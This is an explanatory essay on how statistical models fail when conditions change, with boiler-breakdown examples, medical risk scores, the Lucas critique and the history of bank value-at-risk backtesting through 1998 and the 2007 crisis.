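# When the World Changes Under a Statistical Model: Failures in Finance, Medicine and Forecasting, and What They Imply for AI Safety Evidence

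## How a model fitted to the past can fail when conditions change

A statistical model uses what is known about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will default, how many people will have flu next week, or how much a bank could lose on its trades tomorrow. To build most such models, an analyst chooses a general form, uses past cases to set the numbers in it, and checks the model's estimates against other past cases. If the check goes well, people begin to act on the model. Banks set aside capital according to value-at-risk (VaR), a forecast of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days. Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients to watch. Developers of AI systems now use test results in a similar way in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

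A model's past success is a reason to trust it in the future only if new data keep coming from the same source as the old. Designers usually make this assumption but rarely state it, as Žliobaitė (2010) observes in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a survey of methods for changing data. A regime is a period in which the process that generates the data stays roughly the same. A regime change is a sudden or gradual shift after which relations learned from earlier data no longer hold.

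### Fitting, testing and two ways of being right

Suppose a housing association owns 2,000 gas boilers, half of them less than ten years old, and wants to know how likely each one is to break down in the coming year. According to its records, 5% of the newer boilers and 15% of the older ones break down in a typical year. A very simple model would assign each boiler the probability for its age group. Fitting this model means estimating those two probabilities, its parameters, from past data. A larger model may have billions of parameters, but they are also estimated from past data.

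To check the model, the analyst sets aside some records before fitting and later compares the predictions with what happened to those boilers. The held-out boilers stood in the same buildings during the same years as the rest, so the test shows whether the model fits that period, but not whether conditions will stay the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls this internal validation, and calls testing on cases from another time or place external validation.

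A model can be accurate in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen boiler that broke down than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The boiler model, which uses only age, reaches 0.64. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 boilers with a predicted risk of 15% break down.

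Suppose a hard winter doubles the breakdown rate in both groups, to 10% and 30%. Older boilers still fail three times as often as newer ones, and the AUROC rises slightly, to 0.66. But every predicted probability is now half of what it should be, and an association that hired repair crews for 200 breakdowns gets 400. The AUROC barely changes because it compares boilers that failed with boilers that did not, regardless of how many there are of each.

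The same gap between ranking and probability appears in real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two scores for ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20% or more, using NICE Framingham would lead to far more unnecessary treatment, because it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

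### What can change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. The paper sorts these shifts by whether the inputs, the base rate of outcomes, or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The boiler example shows why these distinctions matter. In each row below, the model still predicts 5% for newer boilers and 15% for older ones.

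| Situation | Newer boilers breaking down | Older boilers breaking down | Breakdowns predicted | Breakdowns observed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years used for fitting | 5% | 15% | 200 | 200 | 0.64 |
| Stock now three-quarters old | 5% | 15% | 250 | 250 | 0.59 |
| Hard winter | 10% | 30% | 200 | 400 | 0.66 |
| Faulty part in newer boilers, older ones overhauled | 15% | 5% | 200 | 200 | 0.36 |
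| Engineers service every older boiler | 5% | 5% | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |

In the second row only the inputs have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The model is as correct as before, but its AUROC drops because the boilers have become more alike and are harder to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same effect in hospitals whose patients are very similar. A falling AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model is no longer correct.

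Researchers do not fully agree on how much a change in inputs matters. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning under Concept Drift* that some call it "virtual" drift, since the correct dividing line between classes stays where it was. But a model only approximates that line, and does so best where it had data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs change and the line learned from the old inputs is in the wrong place for the new ones. The association would face the same problem with thirty-year-old boilers if the records held none.

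The hard winter is roughly a change in the base rate, or prior probability shift. Strictly, this means that outcomes become more or less common while the cases with each outcome look the same as before. The standard example is diagnosis, where an epidemic produces more patients with a disease but each has the usual symptoms. After such a change, a model still ranks cases as well as it did before, but it loses calibration, so its predicted probabilities no longer match how often the outcomes occur.

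Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, the hardest kind of change to handle. In the fourth row, the newer boilers have become the risky ones. The model now ranks boilers by risk worse than a coin toss would, but its predicted total is exactly right, so an association that compared only yearly totals would miss the failure. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it uncommon for the inputs and the relation to change together. Eight years later, Lu and colleagues wrote that this happens in many real applications. The second view seems plausible in a pandemic, which changes both who comes to a hospital and what happens to them there.

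Changes also differ in speed. Some are sudden, as when a new water supply corrodes pipes from the day of the switch. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. In a gradual change, the old and new processes run side by side while the new one takes over, as when the association replaces its boilers a few at a time with a different make. An incremental change passes through many small steps, none noticeable alone. Old conditions can also return. Žliobaitė counts this as drift only when the timing is irregular, as with a hard winter every few years, because a designer can build a season with a known date into the model.

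### Change that the model causes

The change in the last row of the table came from the association's use of the predictions, not from an outside event. The association sent engineers to every boiler with a predicted risk above 10%, and their visits prevented 100 breakdowns. As a result, the model predicted twice as many breakdowns as occurred, and its ranking is no better than chance. Judged by that record, it looks useless, even though the association used its predictions to decide which boilers to visit.

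*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of predictions that change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was about. A prediction can make itself false, as when a report of light traffic draws drivers onto the road. It can also make itself true, as when a video is placed at the top of a web page because people are predicted to like it, and they watch it because it is there. The standard theory of machine learning left out these effects because it treats the source of the data as fixed.

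In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer to Morgenstern. If the outcome responds to the published forecast without jumps, at least one forecast will come true after publication. The boiler policy breaks that condition because the breakdown rate jumps when the prediction crosses the 10% threshold for a visit. When the model predicts 15% for the older boilers, they get visits and 5% break down. If the association refits the model to that result, the model predicts 5%, the visits stop, and the rate goes back to 15%. Neither prediction can be right under this policy, however often the association refits the model.

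The self-fulfilling kind is more dangerous in medicine, because it can look like success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner as a result, which improves the model's discrimination. The paper also proves that, with one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no patient feature, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, and so was no use for deciding on treatment. When people act on a model's predictions, worsening accuracy can be a sign that the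 model has helped, so accuracy figures can't show whether it helped or harmed unless we also know what people did with the predictions.

### Bad models and bad luck

Some models fail in use because they were poor from the start, not because of a regime change. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model too flexible for the amount of data fits chance patterns in its sample. Van Calster and colleagues note that an overfitted model typically discriminates less well on new data and predicts risks that are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Held-out data from the same period normally expose overfitting, so if a model did well on such data and got worse later, a regime change is the more likely cause.

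One example that Van Calster and colleagues collected in 2023 is a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-ray images with an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely above chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from clues about the patient and the hospital's procedures. The held-out images contained the same clues, so testing on them could not reveal the weakness. A change as small as a new scanner might make such a model fail.

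The other possible explanation is chance. With 2,000 boilers and unchanged risks, the association should expect 200 breakdowns a year, but chance alone will spread the count between about 174 and 226 in 95 years out of 100. A count of 215 therefore needs no explanation, a count of 400 does, and counts in between can be hard to judge. If the true rate rises by 5% each year, the expected count is 210 after one year and about 220 after two, and it doesn't leave the range until the third year, when it reaches about 232. Žliobaitė notes that the first signs of gradual drift are easily mistaken for noise. Lu and colleagues treat a statistical test as an indispensable part of drift detection, because without one nobody can tell how likely a difference is to be chance. The range of 174 to 226 also assumes that boilers fail independently, but a cold spell affects all of them at once, so real counts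 vary more widely than this range suggests.

### How far a clean record reaches

The event of interest is often so rare or so serious that the record contains no instance of it. Suppose 300 boilers of a new make have each run for a year without a dangerous gas leak. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each boiler independently has probability p of leaking in a year, the chance of no leaks among n boilers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives no leaks at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small p it is very nearly 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and for 300 boilers it is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

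The derivation uses the same p for every trial, so the bound applies to next year only if p stays the same. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, examine what engineers need before they can argue from a clean service history, and find that independence and an unchanging environment are the demanding conditions. Their example is the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software. They assume that it worked without error in all 116 missions, which would bound its failure rate at about 2.6% per flight. Engineers reused the software in Ariane 5 and tested it less because of its history. The new rocket accelerated sideways faster than the old one, a number went outside the range that the software could convert, and the first flight failed in June 1996.

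A small extension brings the possibility of change into the sum. Let q be the chance that the regime changes before the next trial, and f the failure rate if it does. The upper bound on the chance of failure is then

(1 − q) × 3/n + q × f.

Say the association sees a 10% chance that its gas supplier will switch to a mixture that the new boilers tolerate badly, in which case 20% of them would leak. With 300 clean boiler-years the bound is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, nearly three times what the clean record seemed to promise. Ten times as many clean trials shrink the first term to 0.09% and leave the second alone, so the total falls only to about 2.1%. An endless record would bring it to 2%. (The 2.9% averages over two possible futures. The association will live in one of them, with a leak rate of at most about 1% or of 20%.)

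More trials under the old gas mixture cannot remove the last 2%, because their results depend on the old failure rate, not on q or f. To lower the bound further, the association has to reduce q or f, or show that they are lower than assumed. Halving the chance of a switch to 5%, perhaps through a contract with the supplier, would bring the bound to 1.95% with the original 300 trials, a greater reduction than 2,700 more clean trials under the old mixture would achieve. Tests with the new mixture would provide direct evidence about f. If the leak rate with that mixture were 20%, 14 clean trials in a row would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

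A long record gives some evidence about q, since it shows how seldom conditions have changed, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of years, not the number of boilers. If there was no regime change in thirty years, the upper bound on the yearly chance of one is 3/30, or about 10%, whether the association owned a hundred boilers in that time or a hundred thousand. This bound also assumes that regime changes occur at a steady rate.

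The formula treats the old record as worthless once the change has happened, which can be too harsh. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to either keeping all old evidence or discarding it, and work through an intermediate case in which a self-driving car with a clean winter record has to drive in summer. They start with 80% confidence that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They then calculate the lowest confidence compatible with those beliefs that the car's summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, that confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off at a limit that depends on the starting beliefs and not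 on the length of the winter record alone. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. The assessors had good reason to think this change was harmless, and the old record would presumably count for less after a change for the worse.

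## Rules for trusting bank risk models, 1976–2006

By the 1970s governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Economists fitted equations to past data on how much households spent, how much firms invested and how fast prices rose. To predict the effect of a new tax, they added it to the equations and kept the fitted numbers the same. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this procedure gives no useful information about what the tax will do. The fitted numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people decide differently and the numbers change.

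Lucas agreed that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. He attributed this to forecasters' habits of ignoring data from before 1947, refitting their equations often, and adjusting them when recent errors were all in the same direction. These habits keep a model close to current conditions, but a new policy creates conditions that are not yet in the data. Lucas therefore held that a good forecasting record was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a policy change.

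One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as permanent, but a government fighting a recession offers a credit that firms expect to end. Lucas assumed that capital costs firms 14% a year and that machines lose 15% of their value a year. For a $100 machine and a 10% credit, and leaving out the tax on profits, his algebra gives these costs:

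| Situation | Purchase price plus a year's interest | Expected resale value | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Occasional one-year credits, in a year without one | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| Occasional one-year credits, in a year with one | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only $2.90 a year, because it also lowers the resale value of used machines. In the last two rows, a credit lasts one year and returns after five years on average. A firm that buys in a credit year pays $90 and can sell the used machine for $85 the next year, when new ones cost $100 again. In a year without a credit, the firm faces a one in five chance that a new credit will reduce the resale value. Switching the credit on therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, about 4.5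 times as much as the permanent credit. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion. If credits are frequent and always brief, the ratio is about 7. Lucas expected somewhat smaller ratios in practice, since real firms need more than a year to adjust.

These ratios are calculated from assumed behaviour, but Lucas also pointed to an actual failure. The models of the time contained a Phillips curve, a trade-off in which higher inflation came with lower unemployment. He argued that firms produce more when they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. If inflation stays high, they come to expect it and the extra output disappears. He wrote that the fitted curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the later worsening of the trade-off. He thought economists could still predict responses to a policy if the government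 announced a stable rule that people understood.

Market prices also depend on what people expect, and in the 1990s bank supervisors began to base rules on statistical models of those prices.

### Value-at-risk and historical simulation

A bank's one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) is the amount that its trading losses should not exceed on 99% of days. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) gives the example of a bank that expects to lose no more than $10 million on its positions by tomorrow, except in 1% of cases, so its VaR is $10 million. The hard part is estimating how the combined value of tens of thousands of positions might move over the next day.

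Many banks do this by historical simulation, which the survey *The Historical Simulation Method for Value-at-Risk* (2012) describes as the industry's most popular method. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, given that day's price moves. It then sorts the results from worst to best and reads off the loss at the 1% mark. With 250 days, about one year of trading, each day counts for 0.4%, so the third-worst day is the first to pass 1%.

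Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares and nothing else, and the three worst falls of the past 250 days were 4.1%, 3.2% and 2.9%. Its VaR is $2.9 million. If the market then falls by 20% in a day, the three worst falls become 20%, 4.1% and 3.2%, and the VaR rises to only $3.2 million. Pritsker found the same effect in the crash of 19 October 1987. For a portfolio of US shares, a 250-day historical simulation gave almost the same VaR on the day after the crash as on the day itself. Losses exceeded a 5% VaR on 7 of the 21 trading days that October, when about one would be expected.

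The method reacts slowly because it treats every day in the period as equally likely to happen again, whereas turbulent days tend to come together. A variant gives recent days more weight, and its VaR for the same shares jumped after the crash. But its VaR still rises only in response to losses. A trader who had bet against the market made a large profit on 19 October, so the VaR of that bet did not rise. When the market partly recovered over the next two days, the trader lost more than the VaR on both days. Pritsker proves that under both methods the VaR can rise from one day to the next only if the day's loss reaches the current VaR. If today's VaR is correct, there is therefore a 99% chance that it will not rise tomorrow, even if markets have become more dangerous.

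### The 1996 backtest

In 1993, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed a standard formula for trading risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead, according to an overview from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Many argued that their models were far more accurate, according to an earlier BIS document. The committee agreed in 1996, on condition that banks compare their forecasts with their results. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains how to make this comparison.

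A bank's required capital is normally its average ten-day VaR over the last 60 business days, times a multiplier of at least 3. Banks may estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million therefore needs about $95 million of capital at the minimum multiplier. The multiplier depends on the backtest. Every quarter, the bank counts how many times in the last 250 trading days it lost more than its one-day VaR. Up to four of these exceptions put it in the green zone and leave the multiplier at 3. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises in steps. Ten or more put it in the red zone and raise the multiplier to 4, which would add about $32 million to this bank's required capital.

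If each day has the same chance p of an exception, whatever happened on other days, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct 99% model, p is 1% and the expected count is 2.5. For a model that covers only 97% of days, p is 3% and the expected count is 7.5. The Basle Committee's figures give the following chances:

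| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model covers 99% | Chance if it covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

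A correct model, which covers 99% of days, leaves the green zone about 11% of the time by chance. A model that covers only 97% of days, and so has three times as many exceptions as it should, stays in it about 13% of the time. One that covers 98%, with twice as many exceptions as it should have, stays in it about 44% of the time. Passing the 97% model matters more than the gap between 97% and 99% suggests, because its VaR is about a fifth too small if trading results follow a normal distribution.

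The committee wrote that no single threshold could keep both error rates low, so it created the yellow zone, where the supervisor looks for other evidence. It also preferred a clear but imperfect rule to leaving everything to supervisors' judgement.

### When supervisors may excuse exceptions

In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can show that an increase is not warranted. The committee asked banks to document and explain every exception, and the supervisor's response should depend on the explanation. The increase should apply if the bank recorded its positions wrongly, made an error in calculating volatility, or used a model less precise than those of other banks. The committee was more lenient when an exception came from chance, or from markets that moved further or were less correlated than past data suggested. It wrote that no VaR model can be immune to such moves,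 because all of them use past markets to judge future risk.

The increase is automatic in the red zone, with one exemption. After what the text calls "a major regime shift", volatilities and correlations may all change at once and produce many exceptions for a single reason. The supervisor may then require only that the bank incorporate the change into its model as quickly as it properly can. The committee intended the exemption only for "the most extraordinary circumstances", and supervisors turned to it in March 2020.

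The exemption makes sense as a judgement on the bank's modelling. The binomial calculation treats ten exceptions as ten separate pieces of evidence against the model, but ten that share one cause are closer to a single piece. But if losses have exceeded the VaR ten times in quick succession, the VaR is too low for present conditions, even if the bank's modelling is not at fault. An exempted bank therefore holds less capital than the ordinary rule would require until its model adjusts.

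### Russia and Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The rules took effect at the end of 1997 and soon faced a severe test. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and declared a moratorium on debt payments. Investors around the world moved into safe assets they could sell easily, and the prices of riskier assets fell together.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included well-known financial economists, nearly collapsed in 1998. It was not a bank, so the Basel rules did not cover it, but it relied on similar models. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets describes the episode in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The fund returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. It began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and lost $1.8 billion in August alone. At the end of that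 month it had $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, or less than $1 of capital for every $50 of assets. On 23 September, fourteen firms that had dealt with the fund agreed to rescue it by putting in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% ownership.

The Working Group found that losses in single markets far exceeded what was probable under models estimated in calmer periods. Markets that had moved separately also fell at the same time. LTCM had spread its money across many countries, but in most of them it was betting that the price gap between risky and safe assets would narrow, and in August the gap widened everywhere. Its models also underestimated how much its own trades would move prices, so it could not sell without adding to its losses. Lenders had asked for little information about these risks, partly because of the fund's impressive record.

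The banks came through much better. The Basel Committee's *Performance of Models-Based Capital Charges for Market Risk* (1999) covers about 40 banks in nine countries during the second half of 1998. No bank lost more in any ten-day period than the capital the rules required at the start of that period, and almost half had no exceptions. The committee called this evidence anecdotal, and the six months covered only one crisis. The results show that three times VaR was a large enough buffer that autumn, but not that the VaRs were accurate.

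### Exceptions that come in clusters

Berkowitz and O'Brien's *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) was the first direct study of the models that banks actually used. It compared daily VaRs with trading results at six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000, with slightly earlier data for one bank. Across all six, its tables show 16 exceptions in 3,640 daily forecasts, less than half the 36 that correct models would produce on average, so by this count the banks were too cautious.

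But 14 of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998. The exception rate was 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% at all other times. The VaRs were therefore much too high in calm markets and much too low in the crisis, and the two errors partly cancelled out in the total. Some exceptions were also very large. At one bank, losses on exception days exceeded the VaR by an average of nearly six standard deviations of its daily results.

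A count of exceptions doesn't detect bunched losses because it ignores their dates. Suppose two banks each have a VaR of $10 million and four losses of $15 million in a year. One bank's losses are months apart, and the other's fall on four days in a row. Both stay in the green zone with a multiplier of 3, although the second bank lost $60 million in four days and its VaR was plainly wrong that week. The binomial formula assumes that bunching happens only by chance.

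Berkowitz and O'Brien looked for clusters with a test that the economist Peter Christoffersen had published in 1998. If exceptions are independent, one is no more likely on the day after an exception than on any other day. One of the six banks had 6 exceptions in 581 days, almost exactly the expected 1%, but five of those exceptions fell in the three crisis months, and the test rejected independence. Their version of the test compares only consecutive days, so it can miss looser clusters. Another bank had three exceptions in more than two years, all in the same three months, and passed easily.

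The banks' VaRs hardly reacted to the crisis. Among the five banks that had exceptions, the average VaR in those months was between 20% lower and 30% higher than in the previous three. Berkowitz and O'Brien also tried a GARCH model, which estimates tomorrow's volatility from the size of recent gains and losses. It did not use the banks' positions, but its VaR rose by between 80% and 250% at four of these five banks. Over the whole period, its VaRs were mostly lower than the banks', and its worst misses were no larger overall. But some of its exceptions still clustered in the same months. Its fitted parameters also jumped when the crisis data were added, which Berkowitz and O'Brien took as a sign of regime shifts that a standard GARCH model cannot capture. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examines how bank VaRs performed in the longer crisis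 that began in 2007.

The banks' VaRs were too cautious in normal times for several reasons. The banks' reported results included fees, which the VaR forecasts left out, and some banks added up the VaRs of separate trading desks as if all the desks would have their worst day together. The backtest also penalised banks for having too many exceptions but never for having too few. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, a discussion of the study at a conference in June 2001, Manganelli (2001) called the VaRs "very inaccurate!" and listed that one-sided penalty among the causes.

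### The case for VaR

Supporters of VaR knew about many of these weaknesses. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, showed how to measure the estimation error in a VaR figure and still called VaR indispensable for controlling financial risk. VaR puts the risk of very different positions on one scale, and the backtest lets an outsider check it. Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, replied that he and Jorion agreed on many core points, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice". The events of 1998 gave some support to both views. LTCM's losses fitted Taleb's warning, but the banks' capital, with its multiplier of three, was enough to cover their losses.

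Some critics later argued that the rule itself had made the 1998 crisis worse. In their account, volatility pushed up VaRs, banks sold assets to stay within their limits, and the sales caused more volatility. If so, the policy changed the behaviour on which its own model depended, as Lucas had described. Jorion (2002), in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, answered that required capital moved far too slowly to cause panic selling. The rules demanded at least a year of data and averaged the VaR over 60 days. For a fixed holding of US shares, the requirement based on historical simulation peaked only at the end of November 1998, after the crisis had passed.

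Jorion thought this slowness was desirable, since a bank cannot raise new capital overnight. He tested several methods on about 5,050 days of data from 1980 to 2001. For US shares, historical simulation had exceptions on 1.17% of days, which was close enough to 1% for chance to explain the difference. However, the exceptions were strongly clustered. A faster method had exceptions on 0.97% of days with no significant clustering, but the daily changes in its capital requirement were more than twice as large. A supervisor who wants steady capital must therefore accept some clustering, and Jorion was not sure that clustering was bad in itself.

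That is a reasonable choice for setting capital, but it makes the backtest a poor guide to when a model has stopped working. At the end of July 1998, none of the six US banks had more than one exception on record, so the backtests gave no warning of the crisis that began in August. One bank then had five exceptions in three months, enough on their own to put it in the yellow zone. Those exceptions would stay in its 250-day count for about a year, although the bank had at most one more between November 1998 and March 2000.

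## Value-at-risk in the financial crisis, 2007–2013

For years before the spring of 2007, trading losses at large US banks had almost never exceeded the banks' VaR. By that spring, growing numbers of subprime borrowers, who have weak credit histories, were missing mortgage payments. The market for securities built from those mortgages began to collapse in June, which O'Brien and Szerszen treat as the start of the crisis. They had confidential daily records of one-day VaR and actual trading results at five large banks, from the early 2000s (2005 for one bank) through the main events of the crisis.

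The table below summarises their results. A correct model has exceptions on 1% of days. The size of the VaR is the bank's average VaR divided by the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days, so it is about 1 for a correct model. The last column gives the exception rate of a GARCH model, which updates its volatility estimate every day.

| Bank | Exceptions before June 2007 | Size of VaR before | Exceptions in the crisis | Size of VaR in the crisis | GARCH exceptions in the crisis |
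|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.8 | 4.0% | 0.62 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.3 | 10.0% | 0.08 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 3.4% | 0.78 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 3.5 | 5.1% | 0.30 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0% | not reported | 2.7% | 0.53 | 3.1% |

Before the crisis, the VaRs were about twice as large as they should have been, or more. One reason, as in the late 1990s, was that the banks' results included income from fees and interest, while the VaRs did not. Rules in force since 2013 require banks to exclude that income from the comparison. The same income made the VaRs look more adequate during the crisis, but they were still far too small. Bank 2 had one loss that exceeded its VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR.

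### Why the full record looked sound

Over the whole period, including the crisis, the exception rate differed significantly from 1% at only one of the five banks. A bank with 2 exceptions in 1,500 calm days and 14 in 400 crisis days, roughly the pattern at Bank 3, would have 16 exceptions in 1,900 days. That is close to the 19 that a correct model would have on average. As in Berkowitz and O'Brien's data, errors in opposite directions cancel out.

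The dates of the exceptions gave the failure away. Almost all of them fell in the crisis, and O'Brien and Szerszen's tests strongly rejected independence at every bank. One of their tests uses the gaps between exceptions, so it can pick up clusters that a comparison of consecutive days would miss. It describes the chance of an exception, D days after the last one, as

aᵇ × b × Dᵇ⁻¹.

If b is 1, the chance of an exception is the same every day, as it should be. If b is below 1, an exception is most likely soon after the previous one and becomes less likely as days pass without one.

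Checking for clustering is not sufficient either. Bank 2 passed both tests of independence during the crisis because its exceptions were spread throughout the period. But its losses exceeded its VaR on one day in ten, which is ten times too often. A supervisor needs to count exceptions as well as check their dates, and the count is informative only over a period short enough to fall within one regime.

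### How long a window takes to catch up

Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation. The five banks used between one and five years of past market data, with an average of about three. Some updated the data daily and others only quarterly, with an average lag of about a month.

Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution around zero, and their standard deviation suddenly doubles. A correct 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. Measured against the new, larger standard deviation, the old VaR is only 1.16, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days. The VaR then rises as days from the new regime enter the window. If they make up a share s of it, and σ is the old standard deviation, the VaR is the V that solves

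s × Φ(−V/2σ) + (1 − s) × Φ(−V/σ) = 0.01,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chance of an exception on the next day is Φ(−V/2σ).

| Share of window from the new regime | Time needed, one-year window | Time needed, three-year window | Chance of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | 12% |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 15 weeks | 8% |
| 25% | 3 months | 9 months | 4% |
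| 50% | 6 months | 18 months | 2% |
| 100% | 1 year | 3 years | 1% |

Over the first year this adds up to about eight exceptions with a one-year window and about 16 with a three-year window, compared with two or three for a correct model. A bank that refreshed its data once a quarter could have seven or eight exceptions before its window included any data from the new regime.

At Bank 1, the average VaR little more than doubled, while the daily loss exceeded on 1% of days grew nearly sevenfold. The banks' VaRs also changed too slowly. In the crisis, swings shorter than three months made up between 80% and 98% of the variation in the size of the banks' daily results, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in their VaRs.

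VaR also adjusts slowly when volatility falls. If volatility halves while the window is still full of crisis days, losses almost never reach the VaR. According to *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025), a 2017 follow-up by O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaRs were too cautious again after the crisis.

### What faster models gained and lost

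O'Brien and Szerszen fitted their GARCH model to each bank's own trading results over the previous two years. It estimates tomorrow's variance, the square of the standard deviation, as

b₀ + b₁ × (today's estimated variance) + b₂ × (today's surprise)²,

where the surprise is the gap between today's result and the expected one. Say the standard deviation is normally $1 million and the fitted numbers are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. After a surprise loss of $10 million, the estimate for the next day is 0.02 + 0.90 + 8, or 8.92. That is a standard deviation of about $3 million, so the VaR triples overnight. Historical simulation would have added one bad day to several hundred others.

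Before the crisis, the model had exceptions on about 0.9% of days. During the crisis, it did far better than the banks' own VaRs at Banks 2 and 4, slightly better at Banks 1 and 3, and slightly worse at Bank 5. Its exceptions clustered significantly only at Bank 4, but they were still two to three times too frequent at every bank because the model could adjust to a large loss only after it had happened.

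The GARCH model also overreacted. If the $10 million loss in the example was a one-off and results return to normal immediately, the estimated standard deviation is still about 40% too high a month later. O'Brien and Szerszen found this pattern in the crisis data: the higher the model's volatility forecast, the more it tended to overshoot. At most of the banks, the bank's own VaR was somewhat better at predicting whether the next day's result would be large or small. A bank knows what it holds today, whereas the GARCH model used only gains and losses on past holdings. For the same reason, a risk manager could not use the model to identify which positions to reduce.

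Versions that allowed for more extreme losses helped a little at three banks but not at the two that suffered extreme losses. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model with sudden jumps. It responded slowly because jumps are rare, and estimating how often they occur takes a long history.

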